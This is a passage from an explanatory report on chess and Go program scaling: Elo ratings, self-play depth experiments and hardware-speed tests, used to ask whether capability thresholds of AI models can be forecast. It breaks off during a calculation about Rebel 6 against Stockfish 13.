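# What computer chess scaling experiments reveal about predicting superhuman capability thresholds

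## How playing strength is measured and what counts as crossing human level

People began writing programs to play chess in the 1950s and Go, a board game in which two players compete to surround territory, in the 1960s. For decades the best human players were stronger. That changed in chess around the turn of the century, after IBM's Deep Blue won a match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and in Go around 2017, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie. Because every game has a definite result, both fields have long records of how strong the programs were, on the kind of numerical scale used to rate human players.

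Those records bear on whether a steady rise in machines' strength at a game would have let people predict when they would pass the best humans. If so, that might help people foresee when AI models will acquire dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems or guiding a novice toward a weapon. A capability threshold is a level of AI ability, fixed in advance, at which a developer commits to stronger safeguards. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) argues that for some dangerous abilities, most of the harm may come from crossing such a threshold, and further improvement may matter much less.

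Answering the question requires a scale for strength and exact definitions of "pass the best humans" and "steadily", each of which can mean several things.

### The Elo scale

Arpad Elo, an American physics professor and chess master, devised the standard scale of chess strength. It rests on one assumption: the gap between two players' ratings determines what share of the points each can expect when they meet. A win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0, so a player's expected score is the chance of winning plus half the chance of drawing. For a player whose rating is d points above the opponent's, the usual formula is

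expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The international chess federation, FIDE (2023), uses a slightly different curve, which it publishes as a table in its rating regulations. The two curves agree closely except when the rating difference is large.

| Rating lead (d) | Expected score by the formula | Odds | Expected score in FIDE's table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 to 1 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 1.8 to 1 | 0.64 |
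| 200 | 0.76 | 3.2 to 1 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 0.91 | 10 to 1 | 0.92 |
| 800 | 0.99 | 100 to 1 | 1.00 |

An expected score doesn't specify the mix of wins, draws and losses. A player with an expected score of 0.75 might win three games in four and lose the other, or win half and draw half.

Real results follow the Elo curve only roughly. ChessBase's *The Elo rating system* compares the formula with tournament results, including 836 games in which the rating gap was exactly 400 points. The favorites scored 88.2% in those games, while the formula predicts 90.9%. Under the formula, a score of 88.2% corresponds to a lead of about 350 points, roughly 50 fewer than the actual gap.

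After each rating period, FIDE changes a player's rating by the difference between their actual and expected scores, multiplied by a factor K. K is 40 for newcomers, 20 for most players below 2400 and 10 for anyone who has reached 2400. Researchers who rate programs usually skip these updates and fit all the results at once with the Bradley-Terry model, an older model of contests that also underlies the Elo formula. The model gives each player a positive strength γ and sets the expected score of player i against player j at γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ). Fogelson and colleagues compare this to a lottery in which each player holds as many tickets as its strength and a single draw picks the winner.

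The Elo rating r expresses the same strength, γ, on a logarithmic scale. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022) gives the relation as r = 400 log₁₀ γ, so a lead of 400 points means ten times the strength, and a lead of 800 points means a hundred times. Substituting this relation into the lottery formula gives the Elo formula.

Suppose a program gains c rating points with every tenfold increase in compute, the amount of calculation it uses in training or in choosing a move. Its rating is then a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of compute, while its strength follows a power law, growing as compute raised to the power c/400. If c is 200, a program with a hundred times the compute of its rival is ten times as strong and can expect 91% of the points. On a graph of ratings, each equal step up therefore multiplies strength by the same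 factor, and requires multiplying compute by a constant factor too.

Multiplying every player's strength by the same constant adds the same number to every rating and changes no prediction. The scale's zero point is therefore a convention, and FIDE's regulations call the scale "an arbitrary one". *ArtifactArena* (2026), a tournament between objects that AI models designed, fixes the average rating at 1000. A rating of 1200 would mean something quite different there than in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), which puts zero at the level of a player that moves at random.

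A rating is also meaningful only within the pool of players whose games produced it. Kenneth Regan notes in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* that games between computers do not connect to the human rating system. A program rated 2900 among programs is not necessarily 100 points stronger than a grandmaster rated 2800 among humans, because only games between the two groups can align their scales. Regan estimates that all the notable human-computer encounters under tournament conditions over forty years total only in the low hundreds of games, with at most a dozen for any major version of a machine. By comparison, the US Chess Federation treats a human's rating as provisional when it is based on 25 games or fewer.

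### Human players on the scale

*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), by the research group AI Impacts, sets the human range from a rating of about 800, for a beginner, to 2882, the record set by Magnus Carlsen in May 2014. Players call someone rated 2200 a "master", while FIDE requires 2400 for the title of international master and 2500 for grandmaster. The lower end of the range is less certain, because FIDE publishes no ratings below 1400 and the beginner figure comes from other rating pools.

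Most of the human rating range lies below the level at which anyone would consider a program a rival to the champion. A beginner rated 800 is 2,082 points below Carlsen's record of 2882, a gap the formula converts to odds of about 160,000 to 1. The grandmaster line, at 2500, is only 382 points below the record, or 9 to 1. A program that gained a constant 50 points a year would need 34 years to get from beginner to grandmaster and fewer than eight more to reach the record.

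Go players traditionally measure strength in ranks. According to *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020), beginners start at 30 kyu and advance to 1 kyu, then through the amateur dan ranks to 7 dan. Professionals have a separate scale from 1 to 9 dan. One amateur rank is worth roughly one handicap stone, which is a free move at the start of the game. Professional ranks are much closer together, at perhaps a quarter to a third of a stone each. Since 9 dan is the top rank, ranks cannot separate the world's best player from other strong professionals, so Go also needs numerical ratings.

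The European Go Federation rates an amateur 1 dan at 2100 points, a 7 dan at 2700 and a professional 9 dan at 2940. These ratings are not comparable with chess ratings, because the same gap can predict a different result. A chess player rated 200 points above an opponent is expected to score 76%, whereas a European 1 dan is expected to score 86% against a 2 kyu, who is rated 200 points lower.

### How a chess program chooses a move

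The mathematician Claude Shannon's 1950 paper *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* described the basic method of computer chess and calculated how long it would take to search every line of play. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so one move by White and one reply by Black give about a thousand possibilities. Over a game of 40 moves by each side, the count reaches 10^120. A machine that examined one line every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move.

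The program looks ahead a limited distance. The possible continuations form a game tree, with the present position at the root and a branch for every legal move. Search depth is counted in plies, and a ply is one move by one player. At the end of each line, the program estimates the position's value with an evaluation function, a formula that turns a position into a number. In Shannon's sketch, a queen was worth 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1. Each badly placed pawn subtracted half a point, and each available move added a tenth of a point.

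The program then works backward, assuming each side picks its best move, a procedure called minimax. In Shannon's small example, White has three moves, and Black has three replies to each. Black's best replies leave White with scores of +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the move worth +1.

Much of this work is unnecessary. If White has a move that guarantees +1 and finds that another move allows a reply worth −7, White will not play the second move, so the remaining replies to it don't matter. Alpha-beta pruning, the standard way of cutting the tree, skips them without changing the result.

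Marsland (1986) explains in *A Review of Game-Tree Pruning* that a search of D ply has W^D end positions if every position has W moves. In chess, W is about 35, so there are 1.8 billion end positions at 6 ply and 64 billion at 7. If the program always happens to try the best move first, alpha-beta pruning reduces the count to about W^(D/2) + W^(D/2) − 1 for an even depth, which is 85,749 at 6 ply and about 3 million at 8. Searching two ply deeper still multiplies the count by about 35, or by about six per ply on average.

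Many later programs lower the multiple of compute needed for each extra ply by searching unpromising moves to a smaller depth, though they can miss a good move for a while as a result. Regan reports that such shortcuts bring the multiple below 2. Each extra ply still multiplies the compute needed, so equal steps in depth require equal multiples of compute. A machine a thousand times faster reaches not quite four ply deeper if each ply takes six times as much compute as the last, and about ten ply deeper if each takes twice as much. Only experiments can show whether equal steps in depth also bring equal steps in rating.

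Depth is an imperfect measure of how far a program sees. If the search stops halfway through an exchange of queens, the evaluation credits one side with a queen it is about to lose. Programs therefore follow captures and similar forcing moves further, until the position is quiet. Some errors remain. Marsland describes a position in which a program searching 8 ply could sacrifice four pawns one after another and count its queen as saved, when the sacrifices had only delayed the queen's loss past the end of the search.

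### Four meanings of "superhuman"

The weakest claim for a machine is that it has won a game against a top player, which takes much less than equal strength. A program rated 400 points below the champion is still expected to score 9%, and over twelve games without draws it has about a two-in-three chance of winning at least one.

A match victory is better evidence, though short matches are noisy. If two equally strong players draw half their games, each has a 39% chance of winning a six-game match outright. With a similar share of draws, a player rated 100 points lower wins about one such match in ten. Even a hundred games can mislead. *CHSM8*, a 2026 paper on a chess-playing neural network, reports that one version of the network seemed to lose 66 rating points in a 100-game trial when instructed to attack at all costs, but the loss over 1,000 games was 165 points. For this reason, AI Impacts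 does not infer from Deep Blue's victory that the machine had a higher rating than Kasparov, and Grace is equally careful about AlphaGo's match with Ke Jie.

A chess rating reflects average results over many games. AI Impacts dates the first program rated above any human to 2006, nine years after Deep Blue's match. Rybka 1.2 was then rated 2902 on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list, and the human record was Kasparov's 2851. The date depends on the two scales being aligned, and the association had last calibrated its list against human players in 2000. Even if the scales were aligned, a 51-point lead would give the program an expected score of only 57%, so the best human would still be expected to take 43% of the points.

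The strongest claim is that no human can win at all. No rating corresponds exactly to this, because the expected score in the Elo formula approaches 1 but never reaches it. If one point in a hundred games counts as close enough, the machine needs a lead of 800 points. Regan argues that a strong enough player could probably draw some share of games against any opponent, which would put a ceiling on ratings. If humans never won but drew one game in ten, they would score 5%, and the machine's lead would be about 510 points however well it played. For practical purposes, chess reached this stage long ago. Fogelson and colleagues observe that any budget smartphone can now defeat world champions.

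A rating slightly above the best human's is about 500 to 800 points short of near-invincibility, a larger gap than the one between the grandmaster threshold and Carlsen's record. Crossing human level can therefore be treated as a period, in which machines go from losing to the best humans to reliably beating them, and we can ask how long it lasted. A forecaster who names a single year has to say which event it refers to. Rating is the most useful of the four criteria for extrapolation because it has a trend both before and after the crossing.

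### Smooth progress and discontinuities

"Smooth" is just as ambiguous without a stated horizontal axis. Progress can be smooth against time, with ratings rising by similar amounts each year; against compute, with each doubling bringing a similar or slowly changing gain; or against effort, meaning the money and working hours invested.

Ratings can jump above their yearly trend without departing from the trend of rating against compute, and vice versa. If a rich company enters a field of hobbyists and trains a program with a thousand times the usual compute, the record jumps in a single year, yet the new program may lie exactly on the old line of rating against compute. A better algorithm can also raise the rating that a given machine achieves without changing the yearly trend, if hardware did not improve that year. *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* quotes a research proposal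 by AI Impacts that therefore suggests looking at recent Go programs as a possible jump in achievable Elo rating, "adjusted for hardware".

*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) points out that when a program's rating rises smoothly and predictably with training compute, developers can plan how much compute to use for the strength they want. The paper discusses programs of the AlphaZero type, which learn a game by playing against themselves. The same relation is less useful to an outsider trying to predict when a program will reach a certain rating. It gives the amount of compute at which the program should reach that rating, but the outsider still has to guess when somebody will use that much.

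For jumps, AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* provides a definition in terms of time. A discontinuity is the number of years of progress, at the earlier rate, that a new result delivers ahead of schedule:

discontinuity = (new value − last value) / earlier yearly rate − years since the last value

AI Impacts measures a discontinuity as the years of progress a jump represents at the previous rate, minus the years it took. In its own example, a quantity growing by 2 units a year last stood at 600, and five years later a new development takes it to 800. That is 100 years of progress in 5 years, a discontinuity of 95 years. In chess, if the best program had been gaining 40 points a year and a new one arrived a year later with 440 points more, that would be 11 years of progress in one year, a discontinuity of 10 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity substantial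 if it is at least ten years and large if it is at least a hundred.

The result depends on the trend the researchers draw through the earlier points. They choose between a straight line and an exponential by judgment, take the average rate between a starting point and the latest one, and recognize a new, faster trend only after two surprising results in a row. A long standstill followed by a catch-up to the old line does not count as a jump. Across 37 technological trends, they found ten large jumps that clearly broke an established trend, but they had looked for trends likely to contain jumps, so the share is little guide to how common jumps are in technology in general.

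AI Impacts calls a jump "robust" only if it departs clearly from an established trend. When the earlier data are few or scattered, a new point far from the trend line may only mean that the trend was poorly estimated. This caution applies to early game-playing machines, because their ratings are often based on a handful of games against humans.

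## Experiments in which chess programs play copies of themselves at greater depth

Researchers can learn how a chess program's strength grows with compute by measuring how many rating points each extra ply adds. The earliest attempts compared different programs. Heinz (2000), in *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess*, traces them to 1978, when Gillogly and Newborn independently related the strength of chess programs to their computing power. Newborn counted the positions each program examined in three minutes, the average time for a tournament move, and compared the count with the program's tournament results. From this he derived the rule of thumb that doubling a program's speed adds about 100 rating points.

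Comparisons between different programs cannot isolate the effect of speed, because a faster program may also have a better evaluation function. A self-play experiment avoids this problem by matching two versions of one program that differ in a single setting, such as search depth, so only that setting or luck can explain a lopsided result.

### Thompson's matches with Belle

Ken Thompson pioneered the method with Belle, a dedicated chess machine that he and Joe Condon built at Bell Laboratories. In an experiment he published in 1982, versions of Belle searching 3 to 7 plies each played 20 games against a version searching one ply deeper. Each extra ply added 246 rating points on average. Condon and Thompson followed in 1983 with a round robin in which six versions, searching 4 to 9 plies, each played 20 games against every other. The average gain over those 300 games was 217 points per ply.

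Belle's rating rose almost linearly with search depth, by roughly 200 points per ply from 3 plies to 9. Most researchers had expected each additional ply to add fewer points than the last.

How much could 20 games establish? Belle at 3 plies took 4 points out of 20 from Belle at 4 plies, so the deeper version scored 0.8. Under the Elo formula, that score corresponds to a lead of

400 × log₁₀(0.8 / 0.2) ≈ 240 points

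The standard error of a score w over n games is √(w(1 − w)/n). For a score of 0.8 over 20 games, this is √(0.8 × 0.2/20), or about 0.09. A 95% range extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 0.625 to 0.975, which corresponds to a rating difference of about 90 to 640 points. Heinz warns that the approximation becomes unreliable when either side has four points or fewer, as the losing side does here, so this range is rough.

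In the next match, Belle at 4 plies scored 5½ points against Belle at 5, which puts the gain from the extra ply at about 170 rating points, down from 240 in the previous match. Both results are compatible with a constant gain of 200, or with a gain that grew. The average gain across the five matches of the first experiment, 246 points, is more dependable than any single result. If the matches had similar margins of error, that average was accurate to within about 85 points either way. Thompson therefore had good evidence that an extra ply added a lot of strength, but almost none about whether the gain changed with depth.

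### Converting plies to doublings

Newborn's rule concerns doublings of speed and Thompson's result concerns plies. The link between them is the branching factor b, the multiple of compute that one more ply costs. A ply requires log₂(b) doublings, so

Elo per doubling = Elo per ply / log₂(b)

With a branching factor of 6, searching one ply deeper takes 2.58 doublings of computation, so 200 points per ply is about 77 points per doubling. Condon and Thompson converted in the other direction, using a branching factor of 5.5 to calculate that Newborn's 100 points per doubling should yield about 250 points per ply. Belle's results matched that estimate from 4 to 6 plies, but at greater depths its rating grew more slowly than predicted.

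Converting gains per ply into gains per doubling of compute matters when comparing programs from different periods, because later programs need a smaller increase in compute to search one ply deeper. A gain of 84 points per ply is 32 points per doubling if each ply takes six times as much compute as the last, but 84 if it takes twice as much. A newer program can therefore gain less from each ply than Belle did and still gain as much from each doubling.

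### The search for diminishing returns

Other researchers repeated Thompson's experiment with their own programs, some varying depth and others varying speed or thinking time. Heinz's survey covers them.

| Year | Program | What the experiment varied | Average gain | Games per match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Belle | Depth, 3 to 8 plies | 246 per ply | 20 |
| 1983 | Belle | Depth, 4 to 9 plies | 217 per ply | 20 |
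| 1988 | TechMate | Thinking time | 156 per doubling | 32 to 1,367 |
| 1990 | Hitech | Depth, 4 to 9 plies | 195 per ply | 16 |
| 1990 | Lotech, a version of Hitech with less chess knowledge | Depth, 4 to 9 plies | 232 per ply | 16 |
| 1994 | Zugzwang | Speed | 109 per doubling | 50 |
| 1996 | Phoenix | Depth, 3 to 9 plies | 228 per ply | 20 |
| 1997 | The Turk | Depth, 3 to 9 plies | About 200 per ply | 80 |

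None of these experiments found a clear decline in the returns from deeper search. Hitech's ratings showed signs of one from 6 plies onward, but from the same depth The Turk's deeper versions scored better and better against their shallower opponents, which would mean increasing returns.

Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues (1997), in *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess*, note that extra plies brought decreasing benefits in Othello and checkers, whereas a chess program searching one ply deeper than its opponent kept scoring about 80%. They argue that returns diminish in chess too, but that programs searching up to 9 plies make so many errors that match results hide the effect. They also blame the unusual length of self-play games, which gives the deeper version many chances to exploit a mistake when it may need only one. Searching a ninth ply could therefore correct fewer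 errors than searching an eighth did, yet lead to about as many wins. Junghanns and Schaeffer (1997), in *Search Versus Knowledge in Game-Playing Programs Revisited*, likewise call the apparently constant gain per ply in chess misleading.

Heinz thought the explanation was premature because nobody had established the facts it was meant to explain. In *Self-Play Experiments Revisited*, Heinz (2000) reanalyzed the published results for chess, checkers and Othello, and the supposed difference between the three disappeared because none of the experiments included enough games to demonstrate diminishing returns. Even in an 80-game match, the longest in any of the depth experiments, a gain of 200 points has a 95% range of about 120 to 305 points. Heinz estimated that demonstrating diminishing returns would take 400 games per version, and measuring them at least 1,000.

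Some researchers studied the effect of depth without playing games. In a "go deep" experiment, a program searches a fixed set of positions to increasing depths, and the researchers count how often an extra ply changes its choice of move. Hyatt and Newborn did this in 1997 with the program Crafty on 347 positions. Between 9 and 14 plies, each further ply still changed the move about 15% to 17% of the time, with hardly any decline. Heinz found a steady rate of about 15% with his own program, DarkThought, at depths up to 16 plies. But a changed move is not necessarily much better, so a steady rate of changes does not imply a steady gain in rating. Guid and Bratko (2007) ran three programs on more than 40,000 positions from grandmaster games and found that the diminishing returns in such experiments depend on how favorable the position is and on the quality of the program's evaluation function,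 so no single curve should hold for all programs.

### Heinz's matches with Fritz 6

Heinz then ran an experiment large enough to meet his own standard. He used Fritz 6, a leading commercial program, so that others could repeat the work, which they could not do with his predecessors' private programs and special hardware. In each of seven matches, one copy of Fritz searched one ply deeper than the other, with depths ranging from 5 to 12 plies. The program picked openings at random from its library and played each one twice, with colors reversed for the second game. To check the setup, Heinz also ran a match in which both sides searched 8 plies, and White scored 52%.

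The final results, from 3,000 games per match, were as follows.

| Depths in plies | Deeper version won | Drawn | Deeper version lost | Score | Elo gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 v 5 | 56.2% | 30.5% | 13.3% | 71.5% | 159 |
| 7 v 6 | 54.8% | 35.5% | 9.7% | 72.5% | 169 |
| 8 v 7 | 48.6% | 40.4% | 11.0% | 68.8% | 137 |
| 9 v 8 | 47.8% | 41.2% | 11.1% | 68.4% | 134 |
| 10 v 9 | 41.7% | 48.4% | 9.9% | 65.9% | 115 |
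| 11 v 10 | 37.5% | 50.8% | 11.7% | 62.9% | 92 |
| 12 v 11 | 35.3% | 53.1% | 11.6% | 61.8% | 84 |

The gain halved, from 169 points for the seventh ply to 84 for the twelfth.

Heinz reported a total of 17,150 games in his technical report of May 2000 and 24,000 in the version he published in 2001. The technical report was an interim account. Its three deepest matches had only 1,050 games each, and Heinz named playing more games as the next step. In the published version, all eight matches, including the check, had 3,000 games each.

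The extra games left the gain for the twelfth ply at 84 points but raised the gain for the ninth from 118 to 134. The ninth-ply match had already reached 2,500 games. If Heinz simply added 500 more, the deeper version took 78% of the points in them, compared with 66% in the first 2,500. Chance would almost never produce such a wide gap, so something besides the number of games may have changed, and the figure of 134 is less reliable than the other six.

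In *Self-Play*, Haworth reanalyzed the final results and found stronger support for diminishing returns than Heinz had claimed. Heinz had calculated a range for each match and checked whether the ranges overlapped. On the interim data, this test showed with 95% confidence that the gains in the first two matches exceeded those in the last four, but it did not show whether the gain was constant within each group.

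Haworth identified two reasons why the test was too strict. When two matches are independent, their random errors partly cancel, so the difference between their scores is less uncertain than Heinz's comparison of ranges implied. Heinz had also treated each draw as though it were half a win and half a loss. That exaggerates the spread of results, because a draw always yields exactly half a point. For a score s and a share of draws d, the variance per game is

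s(1 − s) − d/4

where Heinz had used s(1 − s). In the match between 12 and 11 plies, the correction reduces the variance from 0.236 to 0.103 and the margin of error by about a third. On this basis, the gain for the seventh ply was 169 points, give or take 10, and the gain for the twelfth was 84, give or take 9.

With these corrections, Haworth was at least about 99.9% confident that the deeper version's score falls whenever both sides search two plies deeper. He was only 68% confident that it falls when both search one ply deeper, from the "8 v 7" match to the "9 v 8" match, and between the first two matches the score more likely rose than fell. He wondered whether an extra ply becomes more valuable at first, as programs move beyond nearly random play.

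### How draws affect the measured gain

The deeper version of Fritz lost about as often at 12 plies as at 7, but its advantage shrank because it drew more games and won fewer. Excluding draws, it had 5.6 wins for every loss at 7 plies and 3.0 at 12. Under the Elo formula, those ratios correspond to leads of about 300 and 193 points, a fall of roughly a third, compared with half when draws are included.

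Part of the measured decline therefore comes from the scoring system. As both versions improve, they make fewer losing mistakes, and more games end in draws even when one side still searches deeper. Draws are real results, and a program that draws more is harder to beat. But two strong versions can differ considerably in how well they analyze positions even when the Elo gain between them is small.

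### A later test at up to 15 plies

In *Diminishing return*, a discussion on a forum for chess programmers, Schröder reported that his program ProDeo still gained 93 points when it searched 15 plies instead of 14. That match had only 101 games, so the 95% range is roughly 30 to 170 points. Another programmer, Daniel Shawul, answered with a much larger test of his program Scorpio at every depth from 6 to 15 plies. After about 59,000 games, the gains from each added ply, from the seventh to the fifteenth, were 154, 135, 122, 114, 100, 93, 84, 70 and 71 points.

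A simple formula fits Shawul's ratings closely:

rating = 1037 × ln(depth) − 2397

According to the formula, the gain from the dth ply is about 1037/d points, so equal percentage increases in depth bring equal rating gains, and each doubling of depth adds about 720 points. But if each additional ply requires six times as much compute, going from 8 plies to 16 requires 1.7 million times as much.

Fritz 6 fits the same curve surprisingly well. Its seven gains between 5 and 12 plies add up to 890 points, and Scorpio's formula predicts 908. For Belle's first experiment, from 3 to 8 plies, the formula predicts an average gain of about 200 points per ply, falling from about 300 for the fourth ply to 140 for the eighth. Thompson measured an average of 246, which differs from the prediction by less than the measurement's margin of error. His 20 games per match were too few to distinguish such a decline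 from a constant gain per ply.

Shawul doubted that his results showed significant diminishing returns, because the fitted curve never levels off and would eventually pass 20,000 points. The forum member who had proposed the formula replied that this would take a search more than 200 million plies deep. They disagreed largely about what "diminishing returns" should mean. The gain per ply shrank by more than half, but the data showed no sign of a ceiling. Regan's argument that strong players can always draw some games implies that a ceiling exists, and 15 plies was evidently too shallow to reveal it.

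### Self-play and other opponents

A program's rating gain against a shallower copy of itself may not carry over to other opponents. Both versions use the same evaluation function and share its errors, and the deeper one searches nearly everything the other does and more. Against an unrelated program or a human, differences in knowledge and style also affect the result, so an extra ply may matter less.

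The available figures are consistent with self-play somewhat exaggerating rating gains. Self-play yielded 109 points per doubling for Zugzwang and 156 for TechMate. In a 2001 newsgroup discussion, Stertenbrink cited a figure of 70 points per doubling from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, whose rating list comes from games between different programs. The comparison is loose because the programs on the Swedish list in 2001 ran on faster computers than the earlier self-play programs did, so diminishing returns alone could account for some of the gap. Experiments that run programs on slower and faster hardware are a more direct test.

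Self-play can also understate an improvement. In *Issue with self play testing*, CRoberson describes adding knowledge about king attacks to a program called Ares. The new version beat the old one by 28 points, but the old version never launched such attacks, so the matches did not test the new version's ability to defend against them. CRoberson guessed that the true gain might be twice as large. This problem affects changes in knowledge more than changes in depth, since searching deeper with the same evaluation function adds no knowledge that the opponent lacks.

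### What "fixed depth" means

Chess programs rarely examine every line to the same length, even when set to a fixed depth. When researchers set Fritz 6 to 12 plies, they limited the main search to 12 rounds of deepening, but within each round the program still followed forcing lines further and cut unpromising ones short. A 12-ply search by Fritz is therefore not the same amount of search as a 12-ply search by Belle, so the close match between Fritz and Scorpio may be partly luck. Heinz (2003) returned to this problem in a follow-up article, along with the detection of duplicate games and the use of opening libraries.

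Fixed-depth games also differ from timed games in the endgame. With few pieces left, each position offers fewer moves, and a program with a time limit uses the time saved to search deeper, which a fixed depth prevents. To imitate timed play in some of his tests, Schröder raised ProDeo's depth as pieces left the board, by one ply once the queens were gone and by five in endings with only kings and pawns.

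### What an observer could have inferred in 1982

Thompson's results gave good reason in 1982 to think that faster hardware would keep making chess programs stronger. They showed no barrier up to 8 plies, and the average gain was large even at the low end of its margin of error. Estimating the depth at which a machine would match the world champion required extrapolating further.

In the Computer History Museum's *Thompson, Ken oral history* (2005), Thompson recalled that Belle searched 8 plies comfortably and was probably rated about 2300. In the early 1980s, he roughly calculated that a machine searching 12 or 13 plies could compete for the world title. A linear extrapolation at 200 points per ply would have required only 10 plies to match a champion rated, say, 2700. Thompson recalled believing that the curve of rating against depth would eventually flatten, but that his data came from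 its steep part and could not show where.

Converting a search depth into a date requires two more assumptions. In the following table, these are that each ply requires six times as much compute as the last and that the speed of the best chess machine doubles every two years.

| Assumption about depth | Depth needed | Extra compute | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 points for every ply | 10 plies | 36 times | 1992 |
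| Scorpio's curve, unknown in 1982 | About 12 plies | About 850 times | 2001 |
| Thompson's estimate | 12 to 13 plies | 1,300 to 7,800 times | 2003 to 2008 |

Thompson's estimate of the depth was about right. *A Gamut of Games* (Schaeffer, 2001) reports that Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second in its 1997 match, which is 36 billion in three minutes. With perfect move ordering, Marsland's formula gives 3.7 billion positions for a search of 12 plies and 129 billion for one of 14, so Deep Blue was fast enough for 12 plies but not for 14. The comparison is approximate because real programs order moves imperfectly and the formula leaves out extra search along forcing lines.

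The dates were much less certain. The straight line and Thompson's own estimate, both available in 1982, gave crossing dates 11 to 16 years apart, and Belle's 20-game matches could not show which was right. If gains against human opponents were smaller than gains in self-play, every date in the table would be later. Several forecasters still extrapolated such curves to particular years. One of them, David Levy, later called this practice "the meta-science of prediction in computer chess". The assumption about speed was weaker still. Chess machines became faster partly because ordinary chips improved and partly because someone paid for special hardware, and an observer in 1982 could not have learned from any self-play experiment that IBM would pay for it in the 1990s.

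## Experiments that run chess programs on slower and faster hardware

Forecasters usually know more about how fast computers are improving than about how many plies future programs will search. To relate strength to speed, experimenters keep a chess program fixed, vary the number of positions it can search before each move, and plot its rating against that number. They can imitate slower hardware without using old computers by cutting the program's thinking time, because a fast machine searches as many positions in one second as a machine a hundred times slower does in a hundred seconds. They can also run an old program at modern speed, which helps separate the effects of better hardware and better software.

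### Stockfish at the speed of 1990s computers

In August 2020 Hippke, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong, tested how Stockfish 8 would have played on older computers. Stockfish 8 is the 2016 version of a free chess program that has long been among the strongest in the world. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (Hippke, 2021) reports that it was rated about 3400 at tournament settings on a modern computer. At the speed of a 300 MHz Pentium II, a home computer chip from 1997, its rating was still about 3000. It dropped to Kasparov's level only at the speed of a 486-DX4, a chip available in 1994, whereas IBM had needed a supercomputer to beat him in 1997.

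The follow-up starts from a rating list on which Stockfish 8 had 3302 points when playing 40 moves in 15 minutes on a 2.4 GHz processor. At that speed the program searched about 777,000 positions a second and had 22.5 seconds per move, so the rating corresponds to 17.5 million positions per move. Hippke matched the program against a copy with half the time, then matched that copy against one with half its time, and so on. Twelve halvings, which cut the search by a factor of 4,096, lowered the rating to 1903. The first four halvings lowered it by 97 points in total and the last four by 899.

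By interpolation, Stockfish 8 reaches Kasparov's rating of about 2850 at roughly 83,000 positions per move. In a follow-up, Hippke revised the date when home computers could reach this speed to 1997, because he now used Stockfish's measured speed on old chips instead of general figures for processor speed. The speeds assigned to years before 2000 could still be off by a factor of a few.

The published figures would also allow an earlier date. A 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 ran Stockfish at 6,200 positions a second, so it would search 83,000 positions in 13 seconds, well within the roughly three minutes per move that tournament players have. The 1997 date roughly fits a program limited to one second per move.

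A separate test supports the figure of 83,000. In *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes*, Meloni used an older program, Fruit 2.2.1, as a stand-in for a world champion because the Swedish list had rated it 2830. Stockfish 13 needed fewer than 100,000 positions per move to beat it. Deep Blue could search 36 billion in three minutes, at least 360,000 times as many. The two programs did different amounts of calculation per position, but that can explain at most a small part of the difference.

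### What a doubling of speed is worth

In Hippke's test, doubling the program's speed from 8.7 to 17.5 million positions per move added 14 rating points, compared with the 70 or so that chess programmers often assume. In *Scaling at 2x nodes (or doubling time control)*, Laskos had found larger gains at comparable speeds in a similar experiment with Houdini 3, a leading program of about 2013.

| Positions per move, in thousands (approximate) | Gain for Stockfish 8 | Gain for Houdini 3 |
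|---|---|---|
| 4 to 8 | 335 | 280 |
| 8 to 16 | 201 | 237 |
| 16 to 32 | 277 | 208 |
| 32 to 64 | 86 | 179 |
| 64 to 128 | 175 | 156 |
| 128 to 256 | 53 | 136 |
| 256 to 512 | 67 | 134 |
| 512 to 1,024 | 108 | 115 |
| 1,024 to 2,048 | 35 | 93 |
| 2,048 to 4,096 | 28 | 79 |
| 4,096 to 8,192 | 20 | 78 |
| 8,192 to 16,384 | 14 | not tested |

Over the eleven doublings that both experiments cover, Stockfish gained 1,385 points and Houdini 1,695. More than half of the difference arose above a million positions per move, where Stockfish gained 83 points over three doublings and Houdini gained 250. The individual Stockfish results are noisy because some matches had only 100 games. Even if 80% of those games were draws, the margin of error is about 30 points either way. The overall decline in the gain per doubling is much too large to be noise.

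A commenter asked whether such steep diminishing returns come from chess itself or from where developers put their effort. Hippke conceded that the 70-point figure was "forum wisdom that is perhaps not the last word" and suggested that where developers put their effort matters. Developers test most changes in very fast games, at a few million positions per move, and nobody tunes a modern program for much smaller searches.

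Laskos extrapolated that Houdini gains 70 points per doubling when it has 4 minutes for 40 moves, 55 when it has 40 minutes and 45 when it has two hours. In *Doubling of time control*, the tester fastgm measured eight successive doublings for Komodo 9.3, with 3,000 games for each, and the gain fell from 144 points to 51. Any figure for the gain per doubling therefore applies only to one program at one speed. At 70 points per doubling, Stockfish 8 would have gained 280 points from the last sixteenfold increase in its search, nearly three times its actual gain.

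### An old program on a new computer

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano wanted to know how readily research improves software, as evidence about how fast AI might advance once AI systems do the research. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), he offered up to $10,000 for an experiment that would distinguish progress due to better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. The experiment would run a new program on old hardware and an old program on new hardware.

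*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (Hippke, 2021) matched Rebel 6 against Stockfish 13 on the same modern hardware. Rebel 6, a program by Ed Schröder, had a rating of 2415 on a 90 MHz Pentium in 1996. At first Rebel lost all 1,000 games, which showed that it was weaker but not by how much. Hippke then rented a cloud server and ran 18 games at a time. Over 1,911 games, Rebel drew 18, all as White, and won none.

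Stockfish thus scored 1,902 points to Rebel's 9. Under the Elo formula, its lead is

400 × log₁₀(1902 / 9) ≈ 930 points

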